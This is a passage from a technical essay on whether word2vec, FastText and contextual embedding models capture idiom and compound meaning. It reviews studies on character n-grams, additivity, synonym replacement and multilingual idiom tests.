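Compounds written as one word show whether shared character sequences matter after training. Bojanowski and colleagues removed each character sequence from a word's vector in turn and recorded which removals changed the vector's direction most. For "starfish", the three most important sequences were "fish", "fish›" and "star". A starfish isn't a fish, so the spelling adds misleading information to its vector.

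Hyphenated words are even closer to merged phrases. The nearest neighbours of "tech-rich" were "tech-dominated" and "tech-heavy" in FastText, but "technology-heavy" and ".ixic", a stock index symbol, in skip-gram. For "english-born", FastText gave "british-born" and "polish-born", while skip-gram gave "most-capped" and "ex-scotland". FastText's neighbours are better in both cases because the meanings of these compounds follow from their parts. For the idiom "red_tape", the same preference for shared character sequences would favour "duct_tape" over "bureaucracy".

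Bojanowski and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but their larger analogy tests show a similar pattern. Character sequences raised accuracy on grammatical analogies from 70.1% to 74.9% in English and from 52.8% to 77.8% in Czech. On analogies about meaning, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 77.8% in English and from 66.5% to 62.3% in German. In a separate German comparison, accuracy on meaning was 65% with only six-character sequences and 62% with the usual three to six characters, so short sequences seem to cause most of the drop.

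### Phrases that FastText has never seen

Word2vec has no vector for a token that was missing from its training text. FastText builds one by adding up only the vectors for the token's character sequences. FastText's *FAQ* lists this as a key feature and mentions that it works for misspellings and for words run together.

FastText works well when the parts of a word reveal its meaning. Bojanowski and colleagues compared "chip" with "microcircuit", one of which was absent from the training text. The sequences of "microcircuit" that matched "chip" fell into two groups, roughly "micro" and "circuit". With an idiom, the parts give only the literal meaning. If "red_tape" is absent from the training text, the only information about bureaucracy in its vector is the little that "red" and "tape" gained from ordinary sentences.

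So a cosine gap for an unseen phrase doesn't reflect how people use the phrase. Under the simple assumptions above, the cosine between the sum and an unseen "red_tape" is 9/√(18 × 26) = 0.42, and training has no occurrences of the phrase to correct it with. The cosine may be higher, because all 17 sequences that "red_tape" doesn't share with its words contain the underscore. If the training text had no underscores, those sequences point to slots that other sequences filled or to slots that are still almost zero. If all 17 are almost zero, only the nine shared sequences contribute, and the cosine rises to 0.71.

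This is easy to miss because the program gives no warning. The library's documentation, fastText's *Python module*, explains that `'red_tape' in model` is true only if the token was in the training vocabulary. The `get_subwords` function lists the sequences that make up a token. The downloadable text files are safer in this respect because they contain only vocabulary words. Vectors for unseen words require the binary files.

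### The official pre-trained vectors

Many people use FastText through vectors that its developers have already trained, and these differ in ways that matter here.

The older multilingual set, fastText's *Wiki word vectors*, covers 294 languages and uses skip-gram with the default settings, so its sequences have three to six characters. The newer set covers 157 languages and uses CBOW on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It uses only five-character sequences, mainly because that makes training faster, according to Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*. Across ten languages, switching to five-character sequences lowered average analogy accuracy from 51.0% to 50.9%, though Czech lost more than five points. With only five-character sequences, "hot_dog" shares no sequences with "hot" or "dog", and "red_tape" shares one with "tape"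 and none with "red".

Grave and colleagues prepared the text by identifying the language of each line, deleting duplicate lines and splitting the rest into words. They don't describe merging phrases into single tokens, so a token such as "red_tape" is in the vocabulary only if someone typed it that way on a web page.

Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, trained the separate English vectors with CBOW. In their experiments they did merge phrases, repeating the process five or six times, but they merged each chosen pair only half of the time, so the separate words kept many of their occurrences. In the Wikipedia counts for "Hong Kong", half-merging would leave "Hong" with about 1,336 occurrences, 83% of them in the phrase. Tian and colleagues' bound on the distance would then be about 0.30, compared with 0.17 without merging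 and 1.22 with full merging.

Merging improved the vectors for single words too, raising overall accuracy on word analogies from 76% to 80%. The model trained on Common Crawl also got 88% of the phrase analogies right, compared with the 72% from 2013. However, the 2017 paper mentions the model with all the phrases only as a planned release. The download page, fastText's *English word vectors*, offers four files, two with character sequences and two without, and doesn't mention phrases for any of them.

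Most of the theory in the earlier sections is about skip-gram, so it applies only loosely to the newer multilingual vectors and the English ones.

The library's `get_sentence_vector` function can be mistaken for a way to get a phrase vector, but it returns a composed vector for "red tape". It splits its input at spaces, scales each word's vector to length 1 and averages the results. Comparing that average with the plain sum gives a cosine near 1 for any phrase, idiom or not. Even if one word's vector is twice as long as the other's and at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.95.

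### Does spelling explain FastText's weaker scores?

In the comparison by Nandakumar and colleagues, FastText matched human ratings much less well than word2vec. They ran two versions of FastText. One was the ready-made CBOW model from Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and the other was a skip-gram model that they trained on the same Wikipedia text as word2vec:

| FastText model | Reddy | Ramisch | DiSCo adjective–noun |
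|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made, CBOW | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Trained on Wikipedia, skip-gram | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The two models differ in training text and method but have similar scores, so neither the text nor the choice of CBOW is likely to be the main problem. Both models use character sequences and phrases written without a space, as in "armchaircritic".

Two explanations remain. FastText may have learned from real occurrences of each phrase, but with shared spelling distorting the vector, or it may never have seen the merged phrases and guessed their vectors from spelling alone. The second seems more likely for most phrases. Nandakumar and colleagues write that only word2vec needed explicit modelling of the phrases during training. In their earlier study, Nandakumar, Salehi and Baldwin gave a pretrained FastText model strings such as "couchpotato", but trained word2vec on text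 in which they had merged the phrases. Word2vec therefore had evidence of how the phrases are used, which FastText mostly lacked.

The results for paraphrases are also inconclusive. Shared spelling should help FastText when a paraphrase reuses the phrase's words, and FastText did beat word2vec on paraphrases in the 2019 study. But in the 2018 study, word2vec scored 0.88 and FastText 0.70.

Both studies cite 2018 work by Hakimi Parizi and Cook on whether character-level language models capture compositionality. These models are neural networks that process text one character at a time. Their design differs from FastText's, so that work doesn't isolate the effect of FastText's character sequences.

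The closest thing to a controlled experiment is Jain's *FastText and Gensim word embeddings*, which tested single words by training FastText with and without character sequences on the same text. Without them, FastText's results were close to word2vec's. It was slightly more accurate on analogies about meaning than the version with character sequences, and far less accurate on grammatical ones. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the cosine gap of phrases, so spelling is a plausible but untested explanation of FastText's weaker scores.

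### Removing the effect of spelling

The simplest remedy is to switch the sequences off by setting their maximum length (`maxn`) to 0. Each word then has a single vector of its own, as in word2vec. Gensim (2018), a Python library with its own version of FastText, switches them off when the maximum length is below the minimum. Gensim uses CBOW by default and the original library uses skip-gram, so a comparison between the two can easily mix up the effect of removing the sequences with the effect of changing the training method.

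To keep the sequences for ordinary words, a researcher can replace each phrase with an arbitrary code before training. Codes like "idiom_017" and "idiom_018" would pull the vectors of unrelated idioms together because they share most of their sequences. Random strings with no three characters in a row in common avoid this. A different rare character for each phrase also works, because a single character with its start and end marks has only one sequence.

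The third option is to train word2vec on the same merged text. The settings should match as closely as possible, including how noise words are sampled. Bojanowski and colleagues drew them in proportion to the square root of word frequency, while word2vec uses the 3/4 power of frequency.

The matched-pair test from the previous section needs one of these remedies if it uses FastText. Its ceiling depends on the cosine between "red_tape_A" and "red_tape_B", which have 34 sequences each and share 26 of them, so the two halves would have similar vectors even if their contexts were very noisy. Shared sequences also affect the comparison with the literal partners, because "red_paint" shares 13 of its 30 sequences with its words and "sticky_tape" shares 20 of 38, while "red_tape" shares 9 of 26.

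Training FastText twice on the same merged text, once with character sequences and once without, would measure their effect directly. An easier first test could use the official English files, which come in both versions for the same text. They may lack "red_tape", but they should contain compounds written as one word, such as "butterfly". If "butter" plus "fly" is much closer to "butterfly" in the file with character sequences than in the other, spelling is the likely reason.

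## Do contextual language models close the gap?

Word2vec and FastText give "tape" the same vector in every sentence, while a contextual language model computes a new one each time. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes their vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, so "tape" gets one vector in "sticky tape" and another in "red tape". BERT and the large language models behind chatbots work this way. Embedding models, which companies sell for searching documents, use the same method to turn a whole text into a single vector.

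In the 2019 tests, BERT and ELMo matched human ratings of compositionality less well than word2vec did. Later models learned from far more text, and adding word vectors works very well for several of them. However, the comparison no longer measures the same thing, so this result may not mean that these models handle idioms better.

### What a small gap means in a contextual model

In word2vec, the composed vector depends on where "red" and "tape" occur, while the observed vector depends on where "red_tape" occurs. With a contextual model, researchers usually feed in "red", "tape" and "red tape" as three separate texts, add the outputs for the two words and compare the sum with the output for the phrase. The model stores no vector for the phrase, so it computes one from the same two words.

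Imagine a network that ignored context and always returned the average of its word vectors. Its cosine gap would be zero for every phrase, including "red tape" and "hot dog". A small gap for an idiom can therefore mean that the network has combined the words literally and missed the idiom. To find out, we also have to compare the phrase's vector with a paraphrase. The cosines in this table are invented:

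| Cosine of "red tape" with | Network that composes literally | Network that has learned the idiom |
|---|---|---|
| "red" + "tape" | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| "bureaucracy" | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Judged by the gap alone, the literal network looks much better, at 0.05 against 0.40.

### Plain addition in commercial embedding models

In June 2025, *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* measured the gap for embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and for BERT. Its main dataset is LADEC, a list of 8,956 English compounds written as one word, such as "bookstore", "waterfall" and "hotdog". The researchers tried to predict each compound's vector from the vectors of its two words, using six rules:

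- plain addition
- weighted addition
- multiplication, number by number
- dilation, which stretches the part of one word's vector that points along the other's
- ridge regression on both vectors
- a small neural network

They compared the resulting cosines with the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". The last column of the table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of cosines for plain addition. It is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less.

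| Model | Addition | Ridge regression | Multiplication | Separation from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.91 | −0.04 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.93 | −0.61 | 0.29 |

BERT has the highest cosine for addition, 0.89, but this means little because BERT also gives random pairs high cosines. The other three models separate the two sets of pairs almost completely. Their divergences are close to 0.833, which is probably the maximum here, since common software takes the square root of a quantity that cannot exceed log 2. If so, only the cosines can rank the rules.

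Weighted addition and dilation did no better than plain addition. All three rules give a vector in the plane of the two word vectors, and the fitted weights were close to equal. Multiplication failed, as expected if the individual numbers in a vector have no fixed meaning. Ridge regression did best, but it needs about 1.2 million fitted weights for the Google model, while plain addition needs none.

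A second dataset combines 25 common adjectives with 25 common nouns, which gives phrases like "red ball" and "metal papaya". Addition scored 0.92 for Google, 0.89 for Mistral and 0.70 for OpenAI. To give a sense of how good 0.9 is, for Google and Mistral "red" plus "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as "red-colored ball" was, and closer than "ball is red-colored". But all these phrases are literal, and the researchers did not run the same kind of test on idioms, such as checking whether "red tape" is closer to "red" plus "tape" or to "bureaucracy".

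In the Mistral model, "beige", "magenta", "watermelon" and "papaya" pulled the phrase vectors towards themselves most strongly, and "brown", "green", "tree" and "dog" did so least. The words with the strongest pull were mostly the rarer ones. In skip-gram theory, the sum of two word vectors is closer to the vector of the rarer word. Mistral's phrase vectors seem to follow the same pattern, which may partly explain why addition works.

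### Opaque compounds in the same data

LADEC contains opaque compounds such as "hotdog" and "dumbbell", but the averages above mix them with transparent ones, and the paper doesn't report them separately. An appendix gives the correlation between the cosines and ratings of how well people could guess each compound's meaning from its two words. The correlation was 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI, 0.22 for Mistral and −0.11 for BERT.

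The correlations support only a weak version of the researchers' conclusion that transparent compounds are close to the sum of their words and opaque ones, such as "bluetooth", are not. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation, so many opaque compounds must lie about as close to the sum as transparent ones do. Most LADEC compounds are fairly transparent, which lowers any correlation. The fairest comparison from the older work may be CBOW's 0.34 on the expert list, which also has few idioms. By that comparison, the commercial models rank compounds no better than static vectors do.

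For Google, the cosine followed how literally a compound uses its second word (0.44) much more closely than how literally it uses its first (0.16). So a compound like "snail mail", whose second word is literal, would tend to look more transparent than one like "spelling bee".

Spelling may also narrow the gap, as it does in FastText. A model may split "hotdog" into the tokens "hot" and "dog", so its input for the compound is almost the same as its input for the two words. The researchers point out that a network can still learn a separate meaning for such a sequence, for example that "blue" followed by "tooth" is a technology. But the weak correlations suggest that networks don't do this reliably enough to move most opaque compounds far from the sum.

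### Made-up compounds and untrained networks

The same researchers made 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut", by recombining the parts of real ones. With Mistral's vectors, addition scored 0.862 on these and 0.854 on the real compounds. They infer that additivity comes from the models' architecture, not their training. But the made-up compounds also went through a trained network, so settling the question would require an untrained one. The result does show that the score depends little on what a model has learned about particular compounds.

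In September 2025, Guo and colleagues published results for an untrained BERT, though for sentences instead of compounds. They used 2,458 requests to a virtual assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the labels "genre", "theater name" and "location". Their test has two steps:

1. Canonical correlation analysis checks whether the labels and the vectors are linearly related. It looks for a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors that correlate as strongly as possible.
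2. A leave-one-out test checks whether the concepts add up. The program averages the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts and sets one combination aside. From the others, it works out the single vector per concept that fits best. It then adds the vectors of the concepts in the missing combination and compares the sum with the actual average.

The baseline repeats both steps 100 times with shuffled labels. SBERT (a version of BERT for sentence vectors) and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small clearly beat the baseline in step 1. Guo and colleagues skipped that step for Llama 2, a large language model from Meta, because its vectors are very long.

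The next table shows step 2 for BERT at different points in its training. The corrected cosine uses the Scaled Similarity formula, with the shuffled labels in place of the random replacements.

| Training steps | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Corrected cosine | Right combination in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 55% |
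| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 48% |

After correction for the baseline, additivity appears within the first 20,000 training steps and then stays about level, although Guo and colleagues describe it as increasing steadily.

The untrained network gives the most informative result. Its cosines are no better than the baseline, yet it ranks the right combination in the top five 44% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Since it has not learned any meanings, the most likely explanation is that requests with the same concepts share words, and even a random network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Additivity therefore seems to come partly from the architecture, as claimed, but that part has nothing to do with meaning.

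Additivity also varies by layer. In a six-layer SBERT model, the cosine rose from 0.89 at the input to 0.94 at layer 5, then dropped to 0.78 at the last layer. The drop is smaller after correction because the baseline fell even further, from 0.83 to 0.49. The corrected cosine was 0.49 at the input, 0.66 at layer 5 and 0.56 at the last layer. The final vectors of the other two models were about as additive, with corrected cosines of 0.56 for the OpenAI model and 0.65 for Llama 2. The parts here are labels like "genre" and the sentences are plain requests, so the test doesn't directly measure how models represent idioms. It does show that a gap measured at one layer may not hold at the next.

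### Replacing an idiom with its synonym

We can test whether a contextual model has learned an idiom by measuring how close it places the phrase to its synonym. In November 2024, He and colleagues applied their replacement test to ELMo, several versions of BERT and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, as well as to word2vec and GloVe. Besides replacing each phrase with its true synonym and with random words, they replaced each word with its own synonym, so "grey matter" became "silvery material" and "eager beaver" became "restless rodent".

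The Affinity measure is the cosine between the compound and its true synonym, minus the cosine between the compound and its word-by-word replacement. It should be clearly positive for an idiom and near zero for a transparent compound, where both replacements keep the meaning.

Averaged over all compounds, affinity was about zero for every model. In natural English sentences it also rose with compositionality, when it should have fallen. The correlation was between 0.51 and 0.58 for every model except LLaMA2, where it was 0.17. "Grey matter" shows how the models differ:

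| Cosine of "grey matter" with | word2vec | BERT | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brain" | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| "silvery material" | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Random words | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

BERT's vector for "grey matter" is closer to random words than to "brain". LLaMA2's is closer to "brain", and its affinity is positive for all six compounds that the paper lists in detail. He and colleagues conclude that none of the models is clearly better than the others, because LLaMA2's average scores resemble those of word2vec. But the similarity between a compound and its synonym should not depend on compositionality, and LLaMA2 comes closest to this ideal. After correction for random replacements, the correlation between similarity and compositionality was 0.38 for LLaMA2 and between 0.57 and 0.67 for the others. Larger models may therefore be getting better at idioms, though one model is weak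 evidence for a trend.

The correction breaks down for some models. In BERT, the random words have a cosine of 0.92 with "grey matter", so the formula divides by about 0.08 and gives "brain" a Scaled Similarity of −1.54.

Cosine similarities look far better for whole sentences. For the six example compounds, the similarity between the original sentence and the version with the synonym was about 0.90 for idiomatic compounds, 0.95 for partly compositional ones and 0.98 for compositional ones. But random replacements also score high, since most of the sentence stays the same, so 0.90 alone doesn't show success. Scores for random replacements rise with sentence length, with correlations between 0.62 for LLaMA2 and 0.88 for GloVe. The correlation was 0.80 for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which the team could test only on whole sentences.

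He and colleagues got much the same results when they put the compounds in sentences like "This is an eager beaver", which give no clue to the meaning, as when they used natural, informative sentences. A model that used the context well should have done better with the natural sentences.

### Searching for the same meaning

Newer embedding models still have trouble with idioms. Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026), in *IdioLink*, tested 24 of them in May 2026. They chose 107 English phrases that people use both literally and figuratively, and had Google's Gemini models write 100 short texts for each:

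- 40 use the phrase literally.
- 20 use it idiomatically.
- 20 are copies of the idiomatic texts with a plain explanation in place of the idiom.
- 20 express the idiom's meaning in an independent text.

Each query is a new text that uses the phrase either idiomatically or literally. An embedding model ranks all the texts by their similarity to the query, and it should put those that use the phrase in the same sense first. If the query uses "break the ice" figuratively, texts about easing tension should rank above texts about frozen lakes. The score, R-Precision, is the share of correct texts among the top 60 for an idiomatic query and the top 40 for a literal one.

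With ordinary sentence vectors, the 24 models scored between 3% and 38%. An instruction that pointed out the phrase and asked for texts with the same meaning added 11 points on average. Using only the vectors of the phrase's tokens, instead of the whole query, added 12. Doing both added 22, and the best score was 59%, from InstructOR-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is newer and larger, went from 25% to 50%.

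Golan Hashiloni and colleagues conclude that the choice of representation matters more than the size of the model. But focusing on the phrase's tokens may mostly have helped the models match words. A program that only searched for the words of the phrase would find 60 texts, 40 literal and 20 idiomatic. For an idiomatic query, 20 of its top 60 results would be correct, or 33%. For a literal query, about two-thirds of its top 40 would be correct. The program would average 50% without any grasp of the idiom, and only six of the 24 models scored above 50% with both improvements.

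Training on 440 example queries improved the models further, even though the test used different phrases. Embedding models can therefore learn a general ability to tell the two uses apart, which their usual training doesn't teach well.

### Where a language model keeps the figurative meaning

A model's vectors can look literal even when the model uses the idiom correctly. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens in two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, mainly in the smallest, a Llama with 1 billion parameters. They gave that model 245 idioms in sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and recorded which words it predicted next. In this example, words like "old" and "sick" fit the figurative meaning, while "angry" and "mad" fit the literal one.

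They then replaced one layer's output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences, which removes whatever that layer had contributed about the particular idiom. In the first few layers, this made the figurative words less likely and the literal ones more likely. For the attention step in layer 1, the probabilities changed by −0.30 and +0.16, respectively. From about layer 4 on, the replacement changed almost nothing.

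Oh and colleagues also did the reverse, copying the early outputs for "kick the bucket" into the sentence "He would kick the container because he was so". The probability of the figurative words rose by 0.17 on average, and that of the literal words fell by 0.29. Copying outputs from randomly chosen parts of the network had almost no effect. The early layers therefore supply the figurative meaning. The network then passes it on mainly through the next word, "because", while a separate path carries the literal meaning straight to the prediction.

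This is a possible objection to He and colleagues' replacement test, which used the vectors of the compound's own tokens from the last four layers. If later words have already picked up the figurative meaning by those layers, those vectors may be the wrong place to look for it. However, He and colleagues found the same pattern in the other layers they tried. Running both tests on the same model and idioms would show how much the choice of layer matters, but nobody seems to have done so.

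### Asking a model what an idiom means

He and his colleagues also asked chatbots five questions, such as whether someone who uses every trick in the book to get a grade is a magician or a determined student. GPT-3 chose the magician, while ChatGPT 4 chose the student and answered the other four questions sensibly. Five questions are too few to show much, but later tests with thousands of items also found that strong models have learned the meanings of most common idioms.

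In June 2026, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, tested nine models on 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. The models chose among four meanings, so guessing gives 25%. First they saw only the idiom, and then they saw it in a sentence or a short dialogue that used it figuratively or literally. These are the results for the two strongest models:

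| Accuracy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom alone, all languages | 89% | 95% |
| Figurative use, Chinese, Japanese and Russian | 97% | 99% |
| Literal use, same languages | 35% | 40% |
| Figurative use, 12 languages and dialects with little online text | 87% | 95% |
| Literal use, same 12 | 59% | 53% |

The embedding models stick too closely to the words' literal meanings, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often make the opposite mistake, choosing the idiomatic meaning when the context is literal.

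The test may exaggerate this. The question asks what the phrase means, which invites the dictionary meaning, and the literal examples were written for the test, so some may be unnatural. Both companies have since released newer models. Many of the smaller models had not learned the idioms at all. Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters got only 33% right when given the idiom alone. Almheiri and colleagues also found that dialogues helped more than single sentences, with an average accuracy of 59% against 54%.

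Researchers often use embeddings to grade tests that ask for a paraphrase instead of a multiple-choice answer, so weaknesses in the embeddings affect the scores. *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (September 2026) scored paraphrases of idiomatic Bangla sentences partly by their similarity in several embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with OpenAI's embeddings, at 0.84, but Phi-4-mini-instruct, a much smaller model, had the highest average across embedding models, at 0.73. If Bangla embeddings rely on shared words as much as English ones do, a paraphrase that hardly changes the sentence could outscore one that explains the idiom.
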